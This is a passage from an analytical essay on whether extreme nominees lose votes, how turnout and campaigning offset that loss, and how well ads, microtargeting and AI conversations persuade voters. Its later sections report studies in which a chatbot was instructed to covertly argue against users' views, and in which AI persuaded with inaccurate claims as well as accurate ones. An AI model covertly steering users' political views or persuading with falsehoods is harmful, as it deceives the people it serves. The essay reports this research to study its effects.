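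Bruenig's point about equal gains matters most for candidates in very safe places and explains little of Jackson's shortfall. If every generic Democrat won over 14% of the people who had not voted for Harris, the gain would be 7.7 points in a state where she got 45%, and 6.7 in Maine, where she got about 52%. That difference explains one point of a shortfall of more than seven. Collins's strength is a better explanation and may account for much of the shortfall, but it cannot apply to every progressive on Abramowitz's list. Bruenig's article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), concludes that moderates have a tiny advantage at best. The Senate figures are consistent with a tiny advantage but don't favour one.

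The 2026 Democratic wave also hid the penalty, because progressives could lose votes and still win. In Political Wire's *Anatomy of a Landslide* (2026), Abramowitz estimates that an average Democrat running for an open seat would have won by about 15 points in a state that had split evenly in 2024. A progressive with a nine-point penalty would still have won that state by six. If a state's lean carried over in full, the penalty would have changed the winner only in states that Trump had carried by about 6 to 15 points.

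The candidates may also have differed less than their labels suggest. Aronoff (2026), in *Leftists Weren't the Only Ones Who Moderated In the Midterms*, argues that progressives toned down some of their positions and that centrists did too. If so, progressives lost few votes partly because they had already moved toward the median voter. That would support the theorem, even though a comparison of results would show only a small penalty.

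### Evidence from outside the United States

Most estimates of the penalty come from American elections between two parties, where party loyalty is strong and many districts are safe. Evidence from other countries is less direct and concerns how candidates behave. The American Economic Association's *Moving toward the center* (2025) describes research by Rafael Di Tella, Randy Kotti, Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons on elections with more than one round, which France uses to elect its parliament. They found that candidates move towards the political centre between the first round and the second, and adjust their messages to whichever opponent they face in the final round.

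Candidates probably wouldn't moderate if they thought extremism lost them no votes. They could be wrong about the voters, and they may only be following the conventional advice. But the pattern fits Schönenberger's finding that American incumbents moderate when they face an extremist.

### Nominees further out than any in the data

The estimated penalty of two to five points comes from studies that compare only the kinds of candidates that parties nominate or come close to nominating. It therefore doesn't show that a party could nominate anyone it liked and make up the loss elsewhere. The primaries that Hall studied, alone and with Snyder, leave out most fringe candidates, and the few who had enough donors to be included may have unusual talents that helped them get that far.

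In an example from Good Authority, Stephen Miller, the adviser behind much of Trump's immigration policy, moves to Maine, beats Susan Collins in the Republican primary and runs for her Senate seat. He would very probably do worse than she would have done. Candidates in ordinary primaries are not that far apart, so an average across those primaries is little help in estimating how much worse he would do.

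The number of votes an extreme candidate loses depends on how the penalty grows with distance from the median voter. Suppose that on the bell curve used earlier, with the median voter at 0, a nominee at 0.9 gets two points less than one at 0.6 would. If the penalty grows in proportion to distance, a nominee at 2.0 gets about 9 points less than the one at 0.6. If it grows with the square of distance, as in the models with squared losses, the gap is about 16 points. Both assumptions are consistent with the same two-point gap between the ordinary candidates at 0.6 and 0.9.

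The available evidence goes against a third possibility, that voters' losses level off as candidates move further out and the penalty stops growing. Hall found that the penalty grew as he restricted the comparison to primaries with wider gaps between the candidates. In state legislatures, replacing the most extreme Democrat with the most moderate would add 12 points of vote share. Good Authority rightly calls this an unrealistic choice for a party to face, but the figure is relevant to how a very extreme nominee would do. It is nearly eight times the effect of one standard deviation, so it is probably based on the assumption that each step toward the extreme loses the same share of the vote.

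Voters' ignorance is another reason to expect a steeper rise in lost votes. Voters who know little about an ordinary extremist judge him by his party label. A candidate far outside his party would be in the news, and his opponent would have the money and motive to publicise what he had said. So the further a candidate moved from his party, the more voters would notice.

Party loyalty could soften this, but Highton and Stone measured partisans' tolerance only for candidates who ran from 2010 to 2014, so their figures don't show how partisans would treat someone far more extreme. The measured penalty is also the vote share an extreme nominee loses compared with a more moderate one facing the same kind of opponent. It shrinks if the other party has also moved away from the center, and it hardly matters in a safe seat. In an evenly divided state or country, however, even 4 or 5 points of vote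 share usually decide the outcome.

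## Whether turnout makes up the loss

In US House races from 1980 to 2012, extra turnout from the base fell well short, on average, of replacing the votes that extreme nominees lost in the middle. Supporters of such nominees often accept that loss but say turnout makes up for it. The penalty measured in close primaries was 4 to 5 points. That figure already includes the extra base votes, because it compares parties' shares of all votes cast in November, so it would have been zero if turnout had made up the whole loss.

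The penalty for nominating extreme candidates looks smaller in recent elections. Either fewer people now switch sides because of a candidate's positions, or extreme nominees have become better at bringing out their supporters. If the second explanation is right, a party could count on that turnout and nominate extreme candidates wherever many of its supporters vote irregularly.

A nominee needs two extra supporters at the polls to make up for each voter who switches to the rival. In an evenly divided electorate where 60% of each side votes, turnout on the nominee's own side must rise by 2.4 points for each point of vote share lost to switching, and turnout on the other side must not rise at all. A good campaign might manage the rise of about 1.4 points needed to offset a 0.6-point loss, but a 5-point loss would require a 12-point rise.

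### How the base responds

The most direct evidence of a turnout response comes from Austin Lloyd Cutler, Hans Hassell and Kevin Reuning (2025), whose work Good Authority summarises. They used surveys from 2010 to 2022 that asked more than 250,000 people to place their US House candidates on an ideological scale. People were more likely to turn out and vote for their own party's candidate if they saw that candidate as more extreme. Seeing the opposing candidate as more extreme had a similar but smaller effect. Cutler and colleagues conclude that any extremist penalty is "largely offset by the benefits of being an extremist candidate".

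Whether higher turnout makes up for the votes an extreme nominee loses depends on the district. Suppose he raises turnout among his own party's supporters by 3 percentage points and among the other party's by 2. These figures are invented, but the surveys also show a larger increase in the nominee's own party. Suppose also that independents make up 20% of the electorate and all vote. The table shows how much turnout changes his lead, as a share of all citizens, and what share of independents could switch to his rival before he was worse off.

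| Own party's supporters | Other party's supporters | Change in lead from turnout | Independents he can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55% | −0.35 | none |
| 40% | 40% | +0.40 | 1 in 100 |
| 55% | 25% | +1.15 | 3 in 100 |

The nominee gains most from turnout in the district his party would have won anyway. In the even district, where the gain could decide the result, it disappears if he loses more than one independent in a hundred. This fits Hall's finding that extreme nominees did little damage to their party in safe districts but a great deal in open ones.

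The surveys may also exaggerate the response, because they record how extreme a candidate seems to respondents, not how extreme he is. People who follow politics closely vote more often and know enough to place a candidate well away from the centre, while someone who knows little about him may guess the middle. Interest in politics could therefore produce the pattern even if nobody came out to vote because of a candidate's positions. The results for independents add to this suspicion. People without a party have no obvious reason to prefer extremists, yet they too were less likely to abstain, and more likely to support a candidate, when they saw that candidate as more extreme.

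Adam Bonica and Jake Grumbach avoid the problem of perceptions by using records of who voted. In Boston Review (2026), they report following more than 120 million people across five election cycles. They compared the same person's turnout in different elections, so lasting differences between people, such as age group or education, could not explain the result. Progressive candidates were "slightly more effective" at raising turnout among registered Democrats. A slight effect could make up for a loss of half a point but not five points.

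Comparing the same person's turnout across elections doesn't account for everything else that changes between them. A progressive may win the nomination in a year when local Democrats are already excited, or when the race attracts more money. The result also covers only Democrats. A candidate who raises turnout in both parties by the same amount gains nothing in an evenly divided district. Hall and Thompson have withdrawn their earlier finding that extremists mainly bring out the other side.

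Bonica and Grumbach also found that moderates who narrowly beat a progressive in a Democratic primary did no better in the general election than progressives who narrowly beat a moderate. This could be because turnout now makes up the loss, or because candidates' positions hardly affect whether or how people vote. The same-ballot comparison by Bonica, Rhee and Studen favours the second explanation, since it found only a small loss even with turnout held fixed. Such close primaries are also rare, so comparing their winners may miss a modest difference.

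The essay's larger claim is that elections now depend on which party gets more of its supporters to the polls. Democrats did very well in 2008 and 2018, when their turnout matched the Republicans', and struggled in 2010, 2014 and 2024, when it fell behind. Few dispute that turnout affects results, but it doesn't follow that extreme nominees raise turnout. The American Prospect (2025), a progressive magazine, attributes the Democratic surge of 2018 to revulsion against Trump and extensive organising, and Bonica and Grumbach themselves write that Democrats of all kinds gained that year. Part of the pattern also reflects who votes in midterms. *Who votes when?*, a study of census surveys covering sixteen federal elections from 1994 to 2024, shows that midterm voters differ from presidential-year voters mainly by age. Low midterm turnout among young people hurt Democrats in 2010 and 2014 whomever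 the party nominated.

### Where the votes came from in 2016

Another approach is to measure how much of the change in results between two elections came from different people voting and how much from the same people voting differently. Hill, Hopkins and Huber (2021) did this for the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections in *Not by turnout alone*. They combined the turnout records of 37 million registered voters in six states with results from individual precincts, the smallest areas for which officials publish vote counts.

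Because the ballot is secret, the researchers had to infer vote switching from patterns across precincts. If only changes in turnout mattered, precincts where exactly the same people voted in both elections should have had the same result each time, and the biggest changes should have occurred where the most people started or stopped voting. In five of the six states, Trump improved on Mitt Romney's 2012 result at almost every level of voter turnover, including in precincts where nearly the same people had voted.

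Hill and colleagues then estimated how each kind of change in who voted had affected the Republican lead. Their records show how many Democrats, Republicans and others in each precinct voted in only one of the two elections. If having 100 new Democratic voters in a precinct is typically associated with a Republican lead that is 50 votes lower, three quarters of them must have voted for Clinton. The sum of these effects is the part of the change due to turnout, and the rest is due to people who voted in both elections and changed their minds. The table shows votes in the average precinct, and positive numbers favor Trump. The extra vote in Florida is due to rounding.

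| State | Change in Republican lead | From changes in who voted | From people changing their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | +37 | +12 | +26 |
| Georgia | −49 | −160 | +111 |
| Michigan | +101 | −102 | +203 |
| Nevada | +26 | +20 | +6 |
| Ohio | +67 | −29 | +96 |
| Pennsylvania | +40 | −10 | +50 |

Trump gained from switching in all six states. In Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania he gained enough to outweigh changes in turnout that favoured the Democrats. In Pennsylvania, 25 people per precinct who crossed from the Democrat to the Republican would have produced the whole gain of 50 votes. Republicans would have needed 50 additional supporters to get it from turnout, in a precinct that cast about 640 votes for the two parties. (People who left the Democrats for a third party moved the lead by only one vote each, so the true number who changed their minds is probably higher.)

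Turnout can matter more than this. In Georgia it outweighed switching and moved the state towards Clinton, and in Nevada it accounted for most of Trump's gain. The estimates for Georgia, Michigan and Ohio are less reliable because those states don't register voters by party. Hill and colleagues had to infer a person's party from the last presidential primary they voted in, and couldn't assign one to people who skip primaries. They also counted anyone who had moved to another precinct as two different people, which overstates the role of turnout.

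McElwee, Rhodes and Schaffner argue in *Why did Trump win?* that turnout may have decided the same election. They report that Black turnout fell sharply between 2012 and 2016 while turnout rose among white, Latino and Asian Americans, and that without these shifts Clinton might have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost any change could have been decisive, even one much smaller than the effect of switching. The two studies disagree about Michigan and Pennsylvania, where Hill and colleagues estimate that turnout helped Clinton. That may be because race and party registration are different ways of guessing how a new voter voted.

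Few people have to switch for these effects to be large. Catalist's *Just How Many Swing Voters Are There?* estimates that about 10 million people, or 7% of all votes, moved from one major party to the other between 2012 and 2016, and about three quarters of them moved to Trump. This net movement of 5 million people changed the lead by 10 million votes, so Democrats would have needed 10 million additional supporters to cancel it.

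Neither Hill and colleagues nor Catalist measured how extreme the candidates were, but the large difference between Trump and Romney may matter. Hill (2017) argued in *Changing votes or changing voters?* that the influence of swing voters should depend on how much the candidates change from one election to the next. A party that nominates someone far outside its usual range would then make the election depend more on people who switch. However, Hill and colleagues note that other research gives turnout a greater role in congressional elections, where most nominees are less well known.

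### Who the non-voters are

Higher turnout can replace a candidate's lost voters only if the people it brings out vote for that candidate. There are certainly enough nonvoters. García Bedolla (2026), in *Activating the Left Out*, notes that almost a third of eligible Americans did not vote in 2020, when turnout was the highest in decades.

After Trump's victory in 2024, many progressives blamed disappointed Democrats who had stayed at home. The American Prospect reports that about 19 million people who had voted in 2020 did not vote in 2024. The pollster Celinda Lake surveyed such people for Way to Win, a progressive campaign group, and found that a large majority had progressive views on the economy, but only 49% said they would have voted for Kamala Harris. Either many of them wanted a more progressive candidate, or agreeing with progressives about the economy isn't enough to make someone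 vote for a Democrat.

Other evidence points the opposite way. A Pew Research Center study cited by Brookings found that people who voted in 2024 but not in 2020 chose Trump over Harris by 54% to 42%, so every 100 of them added 12 votes to his lead. A Republican campaign that turned out people like these without knowing whom they supported would need about 17 of them to make up for one voter who switched to the Democrats. A Democratic campaign that did the same would fall further behind. Two new voters make up for one who switched only if the campaign can pick out its own supporters.

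Academics also disagreed about which candidate non-voters favoured in 2024. The pollster David Shor said they favoured Trump. Some progressive political scientists disputed this with early data from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 respondents that The Nation (2025) used to assess the same question. Such surveys have to establish who really voted, because people often claim to have voted when they did not. According to Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, the result changed once the study's weights relied on official voter records. These political scientists, including Grumbach, now accept that non-voters leaned Republican, though they still disagree with Shor about how much.

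That finding covers non-voters in general, and a campaign can't reach them all. *Did non voters really flip Republican in 2024* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that Bonica and his co-authors looked only at people who were registered but didn't vote. They are a fairly small part of all non-voters, but they are the ones a campaign might persuade to vote.

Berry, Cox and Haile (2025), in *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias*, come closest to identifying marginal voters, the people whom a small push would bring out to vote. They estimated a model in which each citizen weighs the difference between the candidates against the personal burden of voting. People who face a high burden tend to favour Democrats. In most districts, so do marginal voters. Differences between states' voting rules account for only a modest part of the burden, but they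 are enough to decide which party wins the House majority in some years.

Berry and colleagues' result suggests that Democrats should gain from higher turnout, but the 2024 surveys suggest the opposite. Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. *Fighting the Last Election* (Lewis, 2023) summarises research by Spencer Goidel, Thiago Moreira and Brenna Armstrong, who predicted that higher turnout would have stopped helping Democrats after 2016 because college graduates had been moving to the party. Equis' *A change of minds* reports that Trump also gained about 16 points among Latino voters between 2016 and 2024, partly from people who switched and partly from unexpected support among irregular voters. Democrats who brought out irregular Latino voters in 2024 were therefore bringing out more Trump supporters than past elections had led their party to expect.

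Non-voters also don't look much like either party's base. Outside the Beltway's *On the "Moderates" in the "Middle"* quotes further figures from the Blue Rose Research survey that Morris described. The anti-system and affordability groups together made up about 50% of non-voters and 44% of swing voters. By these figures, non-voters resemble swing voters, so a candidate would have to win them over before it made sense to turn them out. That leaves an opening for an unconventional candidate, but not especially for one further to the left or right.

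Zohran Mamdani's 2025 campaign for mayor of New York shows how new voters can help a left-wing candidate in a favorable place. Brookings reports that about 37,000 people registered in the two weeks before the deadline for the Democratic primary, compared with about 3,000 in the same period four years earlier. Even if all 34,000 additional registrants voted for him, they would offset the loss of 17,000 voters to his main opponent. That could decide a primary, where few people vote. It would do much less for a left-wing Democrat in an evenly divided state, where Republicans also vote and have the same chance to register new voters.

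### Turnout across countries and cities

Compulsory voting gets almost everyone to vote. Fowler (2013) studied its adoption in Australia and found that election results and public policy changed significantly when new working-class voters came to the polls. Higher turnout can therefore change who wins by changing who the median voter is, since the theorem concerns the median of those who vote.

For example, suppose that on the bell curve used earlier, 50% of people left of centre vote and 70% of those right of centre do. With candidates at −0.6 and 0.6, the right-hand one wins by 58% to 42%, and the median of those who vote is at 0.18. If everyone has to vote, the candidates tie and the median moves to 0. Each candidate's vote share changes by 8 points, although the median moves by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Bonica and Grumbach advise parties to build an electorate whose median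 voter favours their goals, but one campaign can't move the median far. If 60% of each side votes and a campaign raises turnout on the left alone to 66%, the median moves only from 0 to about −0.06.

Compulsory voting should also weaken the argument for extreme nominees. Wolf and Meir cite Oprea, Martin and Brennan (2024), who argue that it reduces polarisation because voters at the extremes can no longer threaten to stay at home. If everyone votes, an extreme nominee brings out no new voters and still loses people in the middle.

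There is some evidence that parties respond to that threat where voting is optional. Wolf and Meir describe a study by Dreyer and Bauer of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016. Parties took more extreme positions as their electorates became more polarised, but this response faded as turnout rose. Wolf and Meir object that the study uses the level of turnout, whereas in their model only how strongly turnout responds to the candidates should matter.

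The European evidence also applies poorly to contests between two candidates, because most of Western Europe elects its parliaments by proportional representation, under which parties seek a larger share of the vote. If a party has a share s of the votes cast, winning a voter from a rival raises that share 1/(1 − s) times as much as bringing out a new supporter. The ratio is 2 at a share of 50%, as in a two-candidate race, but only about 1.1 at 10%. A small party with an extreme programme therefore loses little by concentrating on turnout, while a party that has to win a majority must bring out almost two new supporters to match each voter won from a rival. Low turnout may pull European parties towards the extremes, but that gives an American nominee no reason to expect the same reward.

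Wolf and Meir also cite Al Yussef, who found that votes in Dutch municipalities were more polarised where turnout was lower. This is consistent with centrists staying at home more often, although municipalities with low turnout probably differ in other ways too. If centrists do abstain more, an extreme candidate does best when few people vote, because many people who would have voted against her stay at home. A general turnout drive would then bring them back.

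## How far campaigns can move the deciding voters

An extreme nominee who can't make up his losses through turnout has to persuade voters in the middle. In the earlier bell-curve example, a candidate at 0.6 facing a rival at −0.2 had to win over about 8% of all voters, or one in seven of the rival's supporters. If campaigning can't persuade that many people, a candidate that far from the median voter needs some other advantage to win.

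### Doorsteps, phone calls and mail

The most direct evidence on ordinary campaigning comes from field experiments, in which a real campaign visits, phones or writes to randomly chosen voters from a list and researchers compare them with the rest. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies, mostly field experiments, with nine new ones. In general elections, contact during the last two months had no effect on average. Their best guess is that such contact wins over one voter in 800, and the highest figure they think the evidence allows is one in 175.

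The new studies were done with a national canvassing organisation during the 2015 and 2016 elections. Canvassers used a persuasive script with some voters and a placebo script with others, so everyone in the first group had heard the message. Few voters in these races had spoken to any other canvasser, so they were unlikely to be saturated with canvassing already. The organisation had also changed votes in a 2015 primary, which shows that its staff could persuade voters.

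Contact many months before a general election did move votes, by about 3 points when researchers asked soon afterwards, excluding one outlying study. But the effect faded before election day in the studies that checked, and the same kind of contact had no effect when it came close to the election. Contact also persuaded people in primaries and in votes on single proposals, where no party label guides the choice. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the autumn of a general election, voters have already heard all the information they care to remember, and most follow their party.

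A well-organised extremist may therefore be able to win a nomination through persuasion, but the same methods mostly stop working on centrist voters. The exceptions don't help an extremist much either. Kalla and Broockman found that late persuasion could work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign spent heavily on identifying voters who would object to them. An extreme nominee is the likeliest target of such a campaign.

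Campaigns can also look for persuadable voters by running experiments early in the year. In their own summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state, targeting voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polling and intuition. Even at that rate, winning over 80 voters in an electorate of 1,000 would take about 1,400 conversations, more than one per voter, and the method works only on the persuadable minority.

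These experiments measure the effect of one more contact in a campaign that is already under way. They don't measure what a candidate gains from a good debate, favourable news coverage or a change of position, so they leave open whether a gifted extremist could win over voters in the middle by other means.

### Advertisements

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed some people current campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement, then asked everyone about the candidates. On average, a campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from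 zero.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found no sign that the small average effect of campaign ads hides a large effect on people in the middle. Independents responded about as much as Democrats and Republicans did. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones, and people in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere.

Little-known races leave more room for persuasion. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every test that American campaigns ran on one commercial platform in 2018 and 2020. The tests included 617 advertisements, all for Democratic or left-leaning campaigns, and more than 500,000 respondents. The figures below are changes in vote choice, which the platform measured immediately after people watched the ads.

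| Races | Average effect | Typical variation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Below the presidency, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Below the presidency, 2020 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| President, 2020 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The 1.4 comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the article's figure of 1.5. The table suggests that advertising does more for candidates whom voters don't know well. That can't explain the whole gap, though, because the effect also halved between 2018 and 2020 in the less prominent races.

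Advertisements have less effect outside surveys, where people look away and forget. From the 2020 data, Hewitt and colleagues calculate that effects are about 100 times as large in surveys as in the field. At that ratio, an advertisement that moved 1.2% of survey respondents would move about 12 voters in 100,000. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured the effect on real votes by randomly choosing the precincts where digital advertisements would run. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times but had very little effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

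Small effects can still add up when a campaign has enough money. Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate of about $200 per vote won through television advertising. Converting 8% of the voters in a state where 4 million people vote would therefore cost at least $64 million (320,000 voters at $200 each). The most expensive Senate campaigns spend that much, but the cost per vote would rise as the campaign ran out of easily persuaded voters, and the rival would be advertising too.

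Campaigns can win more votes with the same money by testing several advertisements, because some are 50% more effective than average and neither scholars nor consultants can reliably predict which. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, testing gains a campaign with $5 million about 15,000 votes, in addition to the 25,000 it would have gained without testing. A campaign with $1 million gains only about 1,600 from testing. Testing therefore helps richer candidates rather than moderate ones, and a rich extremist could use it to offset the votes lost by taking positions slightly further from the median voter's.

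### Choosing the message for the voter

Campaigns might persuade more people by showing each group the advertisement that suits it best. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in 2022 with survey experiments, described in the MIT News article *Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed more than 23,000 people many advertisements about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, and used the results to predict which advertisement would work best on each kind of person. They then tested the predictions on another 5,000 people. Choosing the advertisement by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best one overall. Adding more traits, such as age and moral values, brought no further gain.

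Targeting clearly helped on immigration, whereas messages about basic income moved opinion whether or not the researchers had matched them to the audience. The gain from targeting was smaller in a second experiment about another kind of campaign.

Improving a campaign's persuasion by 70% adds few votes when the original effect is tiny. If contact late in a campaign converts one voter in 800, targeting that improved it by 70% would convert one in 470. The same improvement would matter more in a primary, where contact converts a larger share of voters to begin with.

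AI can write a separate message for every reader, but so far this tailoring has made messages little or no more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but that tailored messages did no detectably better than a single generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, similarly found that GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive when the model was given the reader's politics and background.

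Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found that people rated advertisements as more persuasive when the style matched their personality. Their simulation estimated that this matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. That would be a large number in an election, but people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote. Warning labels may not remove the advantage. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that messages matched to personality remained more persuasive when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

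These experiments vary the argument or style of a message while the policy stays the same. None of them tests the strategy in Titova's model, where a challenger tells each group a different part of the truth about his own policy. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, model another route, in which targeted posts lead voters to learn about their own preferences. The weak results for tailored wording therefore don't rule out larger gains from tailoring the information voters get.

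### Conversations with AI

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows the change in their ratings compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

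| Persuader | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The AI had an advantage largely because it could write more, and faster, than the debaters. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders gave them false information.

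The median voter's influence over candidates depends on her knowing where they stand. A campaign could use a tool that is equally good at arguing true and false claims to present an extreme platform as a moderate one. The campaign could then win her vote without changing what she wants, even though she would reject the platform if she understood it.

Among participants who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. That is far more than the one in seven whom the candidate at 0.6 has to convert, but it measures support for a single policy rather than a vote. The debaters had also picked the policies they expected to argue most persuasively. A vote depends on party, the candidates themselves and other issues too, and few voters in Gabriel Lenz's surveys switched candidates over a single issue.

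Some of the effect may still carry over to how people vote. Argyle and colleagues found that people who read AI messages also became more willing to vote for candidates who held the views promoted in the messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI shifted preferences between candidates. In a general election, however, party labels would also influence people's choices.

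The effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. A campaign could avoid much of this loss by holding its conversations in the last weeks before the election, but its rival could do the same.

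### Voters who aren't paid to listen

Participants in these studies talk about politics because researchers pay them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. Other users had the ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

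Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though Velez and colleagues detected a very small effect on a broader measure of opinion. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The chatbot rarely delivered its covert messages. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Basic income was also a relatively easy subject to raise, because about 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

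Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Even among users who received the covert messages, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users likely to see more than twice as many covert arguments as others were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, so most users saw only a passing remark. Some users noticed anyway, and those with the altered chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

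The experiment tests what an AI company could do to its own users. A campaign would more likely approach voters openly, as some reportedly already do with AI that converses by text message, and would have to get people to reply and keep talking. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that about 0.5% of American conversations with it in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. People who do raise politics are probably more engaged than average and harder to move.

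Still, a determined company might do better than this chatbot, which had instructions to be discreet and no special training in persuasion. But the participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and basic income doesn't divide Americans neatly by party. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more partisan issue or in a prominent election.

### The effects beside the 8%

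We can compare these results with the 8% of voters that the candidate at 0.6 needs, but only as an illustration. The comparison assumes that effects add up without weakening, that the rival does nothing, and that a changed survey answer is worth as much as a vote.

| Method | Measured effect | Times each voter would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact late in a general election, best guess | 0.125 points | 64 |
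| The same, most optimistic figure | 0.57 points | 14 |
| Presidential advertisement, in a survey | 0.8 points | 10 |
| Advertisement in a 2018 race below the presidency, in a survey | 2.3 points | 3 to 4 |
| Eight weeks of covert AI argument on a policy | 1 point | 8 |
| One open AI conversation on a policy | 21 points | 0.4 |

Only the last method looks able to produce 8% by itself. About 38% of voters would have to hold such a conversation shortly before the election, and it would have to move their votes as much as it moved opinions of a cash payment. If it moved votes by 4 points, every voter would need two conversations. If the 21-point effect faded as much as the effects in the British experiments did, about 3 points would remain after some months.

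The table uses averages, but voters between 0 and 0.2 prefer the rival only slightly, so they should be easier to win over than average. The evidence for this is mixed. Independents responded a little more than partisans in the tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, but not in the 2016 experiments. In the open conversations about basic income, people with moderate views may have moved more than people with strong ones, but that result depends on how Velez and colleagues analysed the data.

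A candidate who needs to win over 1% of voters, rather than 8%, could plausibly do so with a well-funded campaign in a race that few people follow.

### When both sides persuade

One old explanation for small campaign effects is that the two sides' campaigns have large effects that cancel out. Experiments that randomly choose which voters to contact can test this, because the rival doesn't know who was contacted and can't aim a reply at them. Kalla and Broockman point out that their estimate of zero effect therefore means the contact itself did nothing, rather than that the other side undid it.

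The cancelling out of opposing campaigns could matter more with AI, because its effects are large enough to cancel. In the example, the candidate starts with 42% and the rival with 58%. If each converts one in seven of the other's supporters, the candidate loses 6 points and gains 8.3, ending with 44.3%. He gains overall because the rival has more supporters to lose, but he is still well short of a tie. If the campaigns were equally effective, each would have to convert half of the other's supporters to produce a tie.

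If the rival's campaign is weaker and converts only one in 20, the candidate ends with 48.2%. The limit on extreme winners therefore loosens most when one side has a better tool, more money or more willing listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this risk. They add that if both sides have the best AI, power may pass to the companies that supply it, since those companies can decide which positions their systems will argue for. A supplier that refused to argue for one side's platform would weaken that side's campaign.

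The experiments with AI probably overstate how much of its effect on voters would last in a real campaign, because nobody argued the opposite case to the participants afterwards. Research that Kalla and Broockman review suggests that hearing both sides often removes the effect of how either one frames an issue. It's less clear that hearing both sides would remove the effect of new information, which seems to make AI persuasive.

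### If persuasion became cheap

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what a ruling elite would do if it could change public opinion at low cost. The elite needs the support of half the public to carry out whichever of two policies it wants, and it may want the other policy next time. It can pay to shift opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

A single elite never moves opinion away from an even split and often moves it closer, because an even split makes it easier to change policy later. If 90% of the public supports one policy and the elite later wants the other, it has to convert 40% of the public, compared with almost nobody if opinion is already evenly split. The fewer resources persuasion takes, the faster the elite moves opinion towards an even split.

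Two elites with opposite aims that take turns in power may behave differently, because the rival can also easily win over an evenly split public. Suppose an elite values getting its policy at 1, and shifting a share x of the public costs 40x². The rival will pay to shift at most 16% of the public, since 40 × 0.158² is about 1, so a majority of 66% is safe from it. A leader who starts with 60% support can reach 66% for about 0.13. If she has an even chance of wanting the same policy next time, and discounts the future by a tenth, the safe majority is worth 0.45 to her, so she pays for it.

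If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to 10x², the rival can afford to shift up to 32% of the public, so a majority is safe only if it reaches 82%. Getting there would cost the leader about 0.47, more than it is worth to her, so she leaves opinion at 60%. The rival can then overturn her majority for 0.1. If the cost falls below 4x², even unanimous support is not safe. In Kunievsky's simulations over longer periods, opinion likewise stays near consensus when persuasion is expensive and moves to an even split when it is cheap for both elites.

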